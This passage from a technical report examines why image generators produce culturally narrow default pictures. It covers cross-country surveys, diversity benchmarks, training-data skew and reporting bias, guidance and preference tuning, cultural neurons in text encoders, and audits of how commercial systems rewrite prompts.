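The sample limits what the income result can show. Fifteen of the 27 countries are in Europe, and none is poorer than India. The researchers tried to reach people in 88 countries, but got only two responses each from Nigeria, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and none from Egypt, Ethiopia, Vietnam or the Philippines. Income may matter a great deal across the missing countries, and Basu and colleagues suspect that a wider sample would show a different trend.

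Scores rose with population, with a correlation of 0.64, possibly because populous countries supply more of the training images. But the correlation depends heavily on India and the United States. Recent population figures and the published scores reproduce the 0.64, and leaving out those two countries lowers it to about 0.4. Japan, with more than 120 million people, scored lower than Estonia, which has 1.3 million.

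India's high score is the hardest result to explain. Generosity among Indian participants seems an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised all their ratings, yet they rated prompts that named no country 0.85 above the overall average and prompts that named India only 0.25 above it. Chance is harder to rule out, because there were only 40 pictures. If Indian participants gave one picture a 5 instead of a 2, India's average would rise by 0.075, so two pictures with recognisably Indian details could account for more than the whole gap between India and the United States. The survey supports the broad claim that these two generators' defaults looked much more familiar in some countries than in others, but not a precise ranking.

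### Software as a judge

A survey like this is expensive, and it goes out of date with each new generator. Basu and colleagues therefore tested whether software could do the rating. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, to compare each picture with a description such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". For prompts without a country, CLIP's scores correlated only weakly (0.34) with participants' ratings. In a test with pairs of pictures, CLIP's choice of the more representative one matched the participants' choice 52.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

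The researchers also tried to predict the rating of each Stable Diffusion picture from the rating people had given to the most similar DALL-E 2 picture. The predictions had a mean squared error of 1.39, worse than the 1.18 from guessing 3 every time. The method had only four rated pictures per noun and country to match against. More recent vision models may do better, but most of the later evidence comes from automated measurements, and few of the later studies checked these against the judgments of people from the cultures concerned.

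### Counting the countries in eight pictures

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) examines how much variety a generator offers when a prompt could refer to any country. Its benchmark, CUBE, includes a list of about 300,000 dishes, landmarks and kinds of art and clothing from eight countries. CUBE tests variety with prompts that name only a subject, such as "High definition photo of a monument" or a similar request for a dish.

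The measurement starts with 400 pictures per subject, made from five wordings of the prompt and 80 random starting points. The researchers split these into batches of eight because image services typically return four or eight at a time. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that can interpret pictures, identifies the country most closely associated with each picture. A second model then retrieves the five most similar reference photographs from that country, and GPT-4 Turbo selects the dish or monument that fits best.

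The next step is to work out how many countries a batch effectively contains. If p_c is the share of the pictures assigned to country c, then

effective number of countries = exp(−Σ_c p_c ln p_c)

Suppose that a batch has four Italian dishes, two Japanese, one Indian and one Mexican. It contains four countries, but Italy dominates, so the effective number is 3.4. Eight dishes from one country would give 1, and eight from different countries would give 8. (This is a special case of the Vendi score, a measure of diversity that can also handle partial similarity. Here two pictures count as the same if they share a country and as completely different if they don't.)

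Kannen and colleagues divide the result by eight, which turns 3.4 into 0.42, and multiply it by the pictures' average quality. A model trained on people's preferences between images scores quality from 0 to 1. With an average quality of 0.27, this batch would score 0.11.

The table converts their published figures, before the quality adjustment, back into an effective number of countries per eight pictures.

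| Subject of the prompt | Imagen 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | Playground | Realistic Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Landmarks | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Art and clothing | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

After the quality adjustment, the country scores range from 0.07 to 0.15, which Kannen and colleagues stress is far from the maximum of 1. That comparison makes the generators look less varied than they were. The average quality score never exceeded 0.34, so even a generator that drew eight countries in every batch could not have come close to 1. The unadjusted figures show moderate variety for food and landmarks, and much less for art and clothing.

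Labelling mistakes can make a generator look more varied than it is. People checked a small sample and found that about 70% of the matches between pictures and items were correct, although the country labels alone may have been more accurate. If GPT-4 Turbo assigned two of eight Italian dishes to two other countries, the effective number would rise from 1 to 2.1. The method also must assign every picture to a country, even a plate of grilled chicken that could come from almost anywhere.

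The effective number doesn't show which countries appear, either. A batch split evenly between French, Italian, Spanish and Greek food scores the same as one split evenly between Indian, Nigerian, Brazilian and Japanese food. Kannen and colleagues also plotted how often each country appeared, and found a bias towards popular, well-represented countries, in line with the earlier survey. They then repeated the calculation for continents. For art and clothing, Stable Diffusion XL's batches contained an effective 1.1 continents, so a user who asked for traditional clothing would usually have seen eight pictures from the same continent.

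### Newer generators

Few studies have measured what current generators draw without a cultural cue, and no published study appears to have repeated the 27-country survey on them. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 160,000 pictures of ten everyday subjects, including houses and plates of food, but every prompt named one of 16 countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) also used country-specific prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.3, and cites the 2023 survey for prompts without a country. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) did use unlabelled prompts for life events and religion. Pictures of life events tended to have Western settings, and most pictures for religious prompts, such as "a place of worship", contained Christian symbols. But these pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022.

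*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) comes closest to an update. It covers five open models from 2024 and 2025: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. The researchers had each model draw 36 kinds of subject, from staple foods to brides and grooms, for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and with no country named. They used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers and grouped each model's similar pictures into clusters. They compared how the pictures for each country were spread across the clusters, on a scale where 1 means an identical spread.

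The most similar pair was pictures of the United States and pictures with no country named, at 0.892. China and Korea came next at 0.888, followed by Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The margins of error overlap, so the order could easily change, but the unlabelled pictures resembled American ones about as closely as Chinese pictures resembled Korean ones. In all five models, both the American and the unlabelled pictures leaned towards modern rather than traditional scenes, while results for the other countries were mostly mixed. Pictures of India were often close to both the American and the unlabelled ones, which fits India's odd position in the earlier survey.

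Calling this default "American" goes slightly beyond the evidence. None of the six countries is in Europe or Latin America, so the unlabelled pictures may be just as close to Canadian or German ones. The comparison also uses each model's own pictures of the United States, which may differ from the real country. Reviewers from the six countries rated only pictures whose prompts named their country, so nobody checked whether the unlabelled ones looked American to Americans. The measurement also relies on CLIP, which failed at judging pictures in 2023, although grouping similar pictures is easier than deciding how well one represents Japan.

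*Where Culture Fades* (2025), which covers 15 regions and their languages, describes the results of noun-only prompts differently, as neutral prototypes that belong to no culture. Both descriptions may fit the same pictures. If a model adds wildlife to its pictures of Kenya and temples to its pictures of China, but nothing in particular to its pictures of the United States, a picture without cultural markers will look most like the American ones. An American may see it as neutral, while a user in Nairobi notices that the kitchen, clothes and street are foreign.

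*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested how two of the newest commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, draw people, using the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Depending on the wording, 89% to 94% of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew had one of the two lightest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and none had either of the two darkest. GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men, while Gemini overwhelmingly drew women.

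Asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four generators in *IMPLICIT-Bench* drew a white couple. The four included GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, Google's successor to the Gemini model above. But the researchers selected prompts that produce stereotypes, keeping only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidates for which Qwen-Image's pictures leaned that way. Qwen-Image's rate of stereotyped pictures is therefore probably much lower for everyday prompts than the 52.5% measured on the benchmark.

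The same benchmark shows why national defaults are hard to detect automatically. It includes 35 sets of prompts about nationality. One AI judge could not tell which of two nationalities was shown in 86% of the neutral pictures from these sets, and another could not tell in 93%. Skin colour and apparent gender are easier to recognise, which may be one reason they dominate the research. But they are a poor substitute for culture, because a white couple could be marrying in Texas, Poland or Argentina, with different clothes, food and customs in each.

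Better generators don't necessarily have weaker defaults. GPT Image 2 followed the wording of the neutral prompts in 99.6% of its pictures, more than any other generator in the benchmark, but it also had the highest average stereotype score, at 3.49 out of 5. *DIMCIM* (2025), which tests how varied a generator's pictures are when the prompt doesn't ask for variety, found a similar pattern. Larger models were better at drawing unusual features on request, but their pictures were less varied without such a request. For example, a model may be able to draw idli but never do so when the prompt only asks for breakfast.

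Tests of commercial products measure the generator and any prompt revision together, so the "standard breakfast" that Gemini drew in Kiden and colleagues' workshops may reflect both.

### Stock images for words a generator can't read

A generator can also return the same picture repeatedly because it doesn't recognise the words in the prompt. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues studied this in Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). They call the results "default images", but this report calls them "stock images" to avoid confusion with default outputs. A default output, such as bacon and eggs for "breakfast", is a correct answer to the prompt even if it isn't the one the user wanted, while a stock image has no connection with the prompt. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged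 leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

The researchers wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses and ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog. They generated four pictures for each and sorted the 520 results by eye. Ten stock images recurred, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The researchers used the same seed, the number that sets the random noise a generator starts from, for every picture, which probably made the results more alike. With different seeds, the same prompt produced different stock images that shared some motifs.

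To find out whether this happens in normal use, Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made with prompts of up to 25 characters. They looked for clusters of near-identical pictures whose prompts shared no words or meaning. About 5% of the pictures belonged to such clusters. The share for Midjourney as a whole is probably lower, because with longer prompts the generator can usually draw the words it recognizes.

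Stock images affect some language communities more than others. Someone who types the English word "forest" gets a forest, but the researchers chose "gubat", the Tagalog word, as one of their prompts because Midjourney might not recognize it. A system told that the user is Filipino could choose a better breakfast, but that information won't help if the generator doesn't recognize the word for the dish. It would instead need a larger vocabulary, a translation, or some way to tell the user that it didn't recognize the word.

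The researchers also asked 48 people to rate their satisfaction with four pictures on a scale from 1 to 7. Each picture appeared next to a prompt, but before generating two of them, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word.

| What participants saw | Average satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Picture made from the prompt as shown | 4.6 |
| "Raven" replaced by a nonsense word, with little visible effect | 4.9 |
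| "Leaves and flowers" replaced by a nonsense word, with an obvious effect | 2.6 |
| Stock image for a prompt the generator could not read | 2.4 |

People disliked the stock image, as one would expect. The prompt asked for a woman with a black raven on her head, and one picture only looked as if a raven might be there, yet people rated it slightly higher than the picture made from an unaltered prompt. With one picture per condition, people may simply have found the first picture more attractive. But the result does show that people can be satisfied with a picture that lacks something the prompt explicitly asked for.

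The participants hadn't written the prompts, so they had no mental picture of their own to compare the results with. Someone who had imagined the raven might have noticed at once that it was missing.

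## Why training narrows the default

An image generator learns its defaults from captioned pictures. The way it samples each image and any later tuning on people's preferences can narrow those defaults further. Most of the evidence comes from open models and datasets, which outside researchers can inspect.

### Where the training pictures come from

*Where Do Images Come From?* traces pictures to countries in three large web collections that developers use to train image models: the English part of Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. The researchers sampled up to a million captions for each of 20 common nouns, such as "house", "kitchen" and "flag". A language model found any place names in a caption, looked them up in a geographical database and chose a country. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, about 91% of the countries it chose were right.

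The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's population, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. The study left out broad categories such as food, because they take different forms in different cultures, so it has no figure for breakfast.

A country's share of captions correlated strongly with the total size of its economy (0.82). In Re-LAION, the share correlated only weakly with population (0.26) and income per person (0.22). The low correlation with population weakens one explanation for why ratings rose with population in the 27-country survey, namely that populous countries supply many more training pictures.

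Captions in other languages come from other places. South America supplied 26.4% of the Spanish captions that named a place. But most languages have few captions. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google collection of 100 billion pictures with text from the web. English pages supplied 35.4% of it, Japanese 8.8%, Hindi 0.27% and Telugu 0.04%. The researchers had not filtered the collection by quality or language, so these shares roughly reflect the web.

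Developers usually filter their data, and the common filters remove more of what is already scarce. One keeps only pictures with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *No Filter* by training models that match pictures with text. They trained some models only on pictures with English captions, and others on pictures with captions in any language, machine-translated into English. The captions were therefore all in English, but the two sets of pictures covered different parts of the world.

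The models trained on worldwide pictures recognised 49.5% of landmarks in an international test, against 43.8% for the English-only models. The English-only models sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for Western ones, and one identified the Milad Tower in Iran as Toronto's CN Tower. But they scored higher on ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures, by 70.4% to 68.2%. A developer who checks only ImageNet will therefore keep the English-only filter.

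Another common filter uses CLIP to discard pictures that seem to fit their captions poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and found that it rejected pairs from non-Western country domains at higher rates. This is probably because filters trained mainly on English tend to favour English captions (*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, 2024). Wang and colleagues found that models trained on CLIP-filtered data did well on Western tests but worse on tests of cultural variety.

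These experiments tested models that recognise pictures, not models that generate them. Filtering probably narrows a generator's range too, because it can't learn from pictures the filter removed, but the recognition scores don't measure how much.

### What caption writers leave out

Even a balanced collection could produce a narrow default, because people describing a picture leave out some of what they know about it, a tendency called reporting bias. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared captions with detailed labels for 500 photographs. The photographs had about eight main objects each, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them on average. In a larger set of captions, *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) found that people mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared.

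Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't fix this. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes the omissions to ordinary rules of conversation, such as being informative but brief. People follow those rules no matter how many captions are collected.

Place is one of the details that people omit. In the English part of Re-LAION, 83% of captions about kitchens named no place, compared with 20% of captions about flags. Someone photographing their own kitchen has little reason to write "American kitchen" or "Indian kitchen".

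Missing details in captions shift a default more when some groups leave them out more often than others. In an invented example, a collection has 60 pictures of eggs and 40 of other breakfasts. Caption writers call 90% of the egg pictures simply "breakfast", but only 30% of the others, so 54 egg pictures and 12 others have that caption. Eggs make up 60% of the collection but 82% of the pictures from which the generator learns the plain word. The studies of reporting bias counted omitted objects and did not compare how often people in different countries label their own food. *Where Do Images Come From?* relies on place names, so it can't trace pictures whose captions lack them.

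Better evidence supports the next step, in which a generator reproduces what its training pictures show when their captions leave out a detail. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) used an AI model to answer questions about pictures, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and scored the variety of the answers from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all equally common). It then took training captions that mentioned an object without the feature in question and gave them to Stable Diffusion 1.4 as prompts. The variety score was 0.64 for the training pictures and 0.62 for the generated ones. The frequencies of the answers also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88, or 0.72 when the researchers wrote new prompts.

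*DIMCIM* reports a similar correlation, 0.85, for a Meta model trained only on Conceptual Captions. Ceramic bowls were common and wooden ones rare in both the training pictures and the model's output. But the model drew perched birds by default even though flying birds were fairly common in the training pictures. In such cases, adding more pictures may not be enough to change the default.

### How guidance favours the likeliest picture

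Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step, a neural network predicts what to remove. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described a way to make the result fit the prompt better in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, developers delete some captions at random, so that the network learns to make predictions both with and without a prompt. When it draws, the generator combines the two:

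guided prediction = f(no prompt) + w × (f(prompt) − f(no prompt))

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger weight exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. (Some papers, such as *Can Diffusion Model Conditionally Generate Astrophysical Images?* (2023), use a scale that starts at 0, so their 2 corresponds to a w of 3.)

To see why this reduces variety, let q(y | x) be the share of pictures of kind y that the generator would draw for prompt x at a weight of 1, and q(y) the share without any prompt. Guidance changes the shares to roughly

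q_w(y | x) ∝ q(y) × (q(y | x) / q(y))^w

The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. The ratio in brackets is how much more likely the prompt makes each kind of picture, and raising it to the power w widens the gaps between those ratios.

Suppose a generator has learned the breakfast shares of 40, 25, 20 and 15, and the four dishes are equally common without a prompt. Guidance with a weight of 3 cubes the shares and rescales them. The last column gives the overall match rate.

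| Guidance weight | Eggs | Rice | Flatbread | Idli | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra guidance) | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 17% | 9% | 4% | 34.7% |
| 7.5 | 97% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 39.5% |

Overall match improves each time the weight increases, so a developer who looks only at the average will see progress. But a user who wants idli goes from needing about seven attempts to needing 27, and then about 1,600.

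This result depends heavily on the assumption that the dishes are equally common without a prompt. If they appeared in the proportions 40, 25, 20 and 15 without one, guidance would not change their shares. If people photograph rice with soup and fish at every meal but bacon and eggs mostly at breakfast, the word "breakfast" raises the odds of eggs more than the odds of rice, and guidance would favour eggs more strongly than in the table. Real generators also apply guidance at every noisy step, which only approximates the formula.

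Measured effects are much milder than the table suggests. In *DIMCIM*, raising the weight from 2 to 7.5 on a Meta model lowered the model's score for variety without a specific request from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised its score for drawing requested features from 0.261 to 0.315. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also found less variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5. These tests covered general objects and features, so the loss of variety could be larger or smaller for food.

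Rassin and colleagues found a related pattern across 12 open models. Variety fell from 0.64 in Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 0.47 in FLUX.1-dev, and the models that more often failed to draw the requested object tended to produce more varied images. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 and consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara. The models also differ in size, design and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much guidance contributed.

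A generator that keeps drawing the same picture may still be able to draw others. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found little variation when they repeated a prompt in two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. They got much more varied pictures by adjusting the starting noise, without retraining either model.

### What preference tuning does to variety

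Developers often tune a trained generator on human preferences. People compare pictures, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher on the reward model.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares FLUX.1-dev before and after this kind of tuning, using 3,200 prompts for particular faces, artistic styles, layouts or lighting. The table shows how well the pictures covered the range of styles, how much their lighting and other photographic qualities varied, and how the reward model scored them.

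| FLUX.1-dev | Reward score | Style coverage | Photographic variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| Tuned with Chen and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Tuning with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward score but reduced variety. The tuned models drew nearly identical faces even when the prompts asked for different ones, which is worse than a narrow default. Chen and colleagues attribute this to quirks of the reward model, such as higher scores for smooth, glossy pictures. Their own method corrects for these quirks, and it increased variety on both measures. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar loss of variety as training continues with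 direct preference optimization, another common tuning method. Whether preference tuning reduces variety therefore depends on the method.

None of these measurements concerns culture, but there is still reason to expect a cultural effect, because a reward model gives a picture the same score for a given prompt, whoever is asking. With the breakfast preferences in the example, a generator that only maximised that score would always draw eggs.

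### Cultural content that a bare noun doesn't bring out

*Where Culture Fades*, a paper from November 2025, argues that image generators have narrow defaults because they don't use what they learned about other cultures, rather than because they never learned about them.

The researchers collected 7,932 pictures from 15 language-culture settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Thai, Turkish, Ukrainian and the French of parts of Africa. They gave each picture two captions, one with a bare noun and the other with a cultural description added, as in "people wearing Chinese clothes". They translated both captions into the local language and used them as prompts, so even the bare nouns, which named no culture, carried a cultural cue through their language.

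Two AI models then classified each generated picture as one of the 15 settings or "unrecognisable". Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In a separate test with real photographs, this method was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for human experts.

The main experiments used two multilingual generators, PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion. When the prompt was a bare noun, the judge recognised the intended culture in only about 22% of their pictures. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 25% and FLUX.1-dev scored 15%. Naming the culture in the prompt raised the two multilingual generators' scores to 36% and 44%.

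The researchers then looked for the cause in the text encoder, the part of a generator that processes the prompt. In each of its layers, "attention" values determine how much one word affects another. The researchers compared prompts with and without a cultural description to find the layer where the description had the most additional effect on the noun. This was layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.

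A second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke the activity in that layer down into simpler components, which the researchers call neurons. They ranked the neurons by multiplying how often each one responded to cultural descriptions by how strongly it did, and excluded those that also responded clearly to bare nouns. Each culture had only a few prominent neurons, which differed from culture to culture.

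To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers switched them off while the prompt still named the culture. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They then tried two repairs for bare-noun prompts. The simpler one strengthens the cultural neurons during image generation and requires no training. The other adds a small module to the same layer and trains it on pictures from the collection.

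| Share of pictures with a recognisable culture | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bare noun | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Culture named | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Culture named, cultural neurons off | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| Culture named, random neurons off | 33.0% | 42.5% |
| Bare noun, cultural neurons strengthened | 33.9% | 30.1% |
| Bare noun, added module trained | 36.6% | 32.7% |

Strengthening the neurons brought PEA-Diffusion almost to the level it reached when the prompt named the culture, while strengthening random neurons did not help. The researchers could also get pictures in a Chinese, Italian or Ukrainian style from one English prompt by choosing which neurons to strengthen.

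This repair works only if the system can identify which culture to strengthen. A prompt in Thai or Ukrainian provides a clue, but the English prompt "breakfast" does not.

### Weak activation or missing data?

The strengthening test is good evidence for weak activation. It added no pictures or training, so any Chinese or Italian content that appeared must already have been in the model. *DIMCIM* found the same thing with ordinary objects. Models that almost always drew wooden tables could draw glass ones on request.

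The masking test is limited evidence of what the generator has learned about Italy. Switching off the neurons that respond to "Italian" may simply keep the word from reaching the rest of the generator, in which case the score would collapse whether the generator had learned a great deal or only a few clichés. The researchers present weak activation as a hypothesis with several kinds of support, and do not claim to have proved what each neuron causes.

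Even when the prompt named the culture, more than half of the pictures were unrecognisable or looked like the wrong culture. Missing knowledge may explain some of this, but some prompts asked for objects that may look much the same in Poland and Portugal, such as a metal box or a silver milk jug. The test also rewards pictures that are easy to place, so a generator could score well by adding a recognisable national motif to every milk jug, which would flatten the culture without showing any knowledge of it.

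The trained module further complicates the argument because it learned from new pictures. On 100 captions from outside the collection, it raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15% to 35%, while strengthening the neurons raised it only to 22%. With so few captions, the smaller gain could be chance, but the larger one suggests that training on new pictures helps in a way that strengthening neurons alone does not.

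Training data are also more likely to be missing for cultures that the study didn't cover. Most of its 15 settings involve widely documented languages, and the researchers acknowledge that marginalised communities remain underrepresented. Wang and colleagues trained a recognition model on either 10 billion or 100 billion different examples, using the same amount of computing. The larger collection barely helped on Western tests, but accuracy at identifying the geographic origin of household photographs rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. They think models can learn rare cultural concepts only from very large collections. DALL-E 3's failures with named Nigerian dishes also suggest missing knowledge, at least in that older model.

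The two explanations probably apply to different cultures. A generator that draws eggs for a Japanese prompt may well have learned what miso soup looks like, and stronger activation could make it draw the soup. It may have learned little about adalu, one of the Nigerian dishes that contributors described, in which case developers would need more pictures with accurate captions.

### What carries over to closed systems

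None of these causes is established for the closed generators that most people use. Outsiders can see that Gemini drew bacon and eggs, or that GPT Image 2 drew a white couple, but they can't inspect the training data, guidance settings or reward models behind those pictures. Prompt revision may also add assumptions. *Where Do Images Come From?* says that closed datasets are likely to overlap with open ones to some extent, but that it is unclear how far its findings apply to them.

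The skew in the training data is the safest inference. A company that collects pictures from the web will find few with Telugu or Swahili captions, although it can buy more or give more weight to those it has. Reporting bias probably also carries over, because it comes from how people write. Developers can replace web captions with longer ones written by AI, but those will probably leave things out too, according to *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023).

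The *DIMCIM* test on Meta's proprietary model provides some evidence about guidance from inside a company, but it doesn't show what guidance weight, if any, a commercial product uses. The effect of preference tuning is the hardest to predict. Depending on the method, tuning made the same open model's output more or less varied, so knowing that a company tunes on preferences wouldn't be enough to tell whether its defaults had narrowed.

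## Prompts rewritten before the image is made

In many commercial products, a language model revises prompts before the image generator runs. It usually makes them much longer, and its changes can determine the image's cultural details.

### Why developers lengthen prompts

Newer image generators tend to do worse with short prompts because developers train them on long captions. To counter reporting bias, OpenAI trained a model to write long captions that also cover the background, colours and style. Betker, Goh and colleagues report in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that 95% of the captions used to train DALL-E 3 came from such a model. To make up for the weakness with short prompts, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, expand each prompt to between 15 and 80 words.

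Their instructions to GPT-4 included sample answers. The sample for "a man holding a sword" describes "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. The prompt didn't mention skin, hair or a forest.

Expanding a prompt helps a generator follow it. On a set of test prompts called DrawBench, an AI judge marked 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct when the generator received the original prompts and 81.0% when it received expanded ones. The judge compared the pictures with the original prompts and was told to ignore any objects they didn't mention, so a picture of breakfast could show food the user didn't expect and still be marked correct.

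People with a goal of their own may benefit less from automatic rewriting. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, UC Berkeley researchers found in an online experiment with 1,891 participants that it cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%.

Because of the limit that Wagner and colleagues derived, a rewriter that sees only "a breakfast plate" can't tell which breakfast the user meant. (In a chat product, it may also see the earlier conversation, which could contain a clue.)

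Companies also rewrite prompts to enforce their policies. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts, described branded objects generically and added specific attributes to descriptions of people. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for business customers using DALL-E 3, lists safety, quality and more diverse images among the aims of rewriting.

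### Who can read the rewritten prompt

Developers who connect their own software to a generator can often read the revised prompt, but people using the ordinary web interfaces can't, as Urman and colleagues point out. For its current image models, OpenAI returns the revised prompt to developers in a separate field. In OpenAI's example, the original prompt asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the revision adds that both animals should be "cute and friendly".

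Some developers can also turn rewriting off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that the rewriter for Imagen 4, a Google image generator, is on by default but optional. Microsoft's customers could not disable rewriting for DALL-E 3. Companies can also limit or withdraw access to the rewritten text. Google returns it only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Urman and colleagues had planned to study xAI's generator, but around March 2026 the company began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt.

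Reading one revision doesn't tell a developer what the next will contain, because the language model can rewrite the same prompt differently each time.

### How a rewrite decides what the picture shows

For *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) generated 20 pictures with DALL-E 3 from the prompt "a successful person" and read the revised prompts. A typical revision added a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office overlooking a city skyline. None of the revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, so those traits came from the image model.

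The two steps combine in a simple way. If ρ(r | x) is the chance that the rewriter turns prompt x into revision r, the generator's output shares become

q(y | x) = Σ_r ρ(r | x) × q(y | r)

Suppose a hypothetical rewriter adds bacon and eggs to 90% of its revisions of "a breakfast plate" and rice with miso soup to the other 10%. If the generator draws exactly what the revision describes, 90% of the pictures will show bacon and eggs. Users who mean idli will never get it, even if the generator would sometimes have drawn it from the original prompt. The more closely a generator follows instructions, the more the rewriter's additions determine the picture, so improving the image model alone won't fix this default.

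### An audit of three rewriters

To study rewriting separately from image generation, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room". The prompts covered 14 areas, including housing, work, religion and holidays, but not food. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the wording to avoid Western assumptions.

The team submitted each of the 280 prompts in English without a country, and then in 31 versions that named a place and used a language spoken there. One version asked in Italian for a living room in Italy. Some countries appeared more than once, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. This made 8,960 prompts (280 × 32) in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations.

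The researchers sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They then calculated two scores from the revised prompts.

**The markedness score** measures how far naming a place moves the revision away from the one made without a country. A language model turns each revised prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. For prompt p and setting c,

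markedness(p, c) = 1 − cos(e(p, no country), e(p, c))

Here e is the embedding and cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the revision of "a living room" without a country had the embedding (1, 0). If the American version were (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the markedness 0.2. A Finnish version at (0.6, 0.8) would have a markedness of 0.4. The markedness of a setting is the average over all its prompts.

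A high score isn't necessarily bad, because a living room in Finland should differ from one in Egypt. The researchers were looking for unequal treatment, where the revision changes much more for some places than for others.

**The flattening score** measures whether a rewriter uses the same few words for a place whatever the subject. The researchers listed the words that each revision added, leaving out place names. They then used a standard formula, TF-IDF, to find words that were common for one setting but rare for others. The score is the average of two shares:

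flattening(c) = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the different words added for a setting that are distinctive, meaning they score above a fixed threshold. Spread is the share of prompts to which the rewriter added at least one of the setting's ten most distinctive words. For example, if a rewriter adds 200 different words to a country's prompts and 40 are distinctive, prevalence is 0.20. If at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 revisions, spread is 0.90 and the flattening score is 0.55.

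### Closest to the default, and most flattened

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and settings in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. Any two systems put a given pair of settings in the same order of markedness in roughly four cases out of five.

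Flattening followed a different pattern, with the highest scores in Swiss and Nordic settings. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland in Swedish scored 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

The published word lists show what the rewriters added. The table gives words that ranked among the ten most distinctive for a setting in all three systems.

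| Setting and language | Distinctive words shared by all three systems |
|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | snow, snowy, winter, pine, forest, Nordic, Scandinavian |
| Switzerland, German | Alps, alpine, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, desert |
| Mexico, Spanish | papel, picado (together, cut-paper decorations), tacos, colonial |
| India, English | kurta, sari, saree, rickshaw, marigold |
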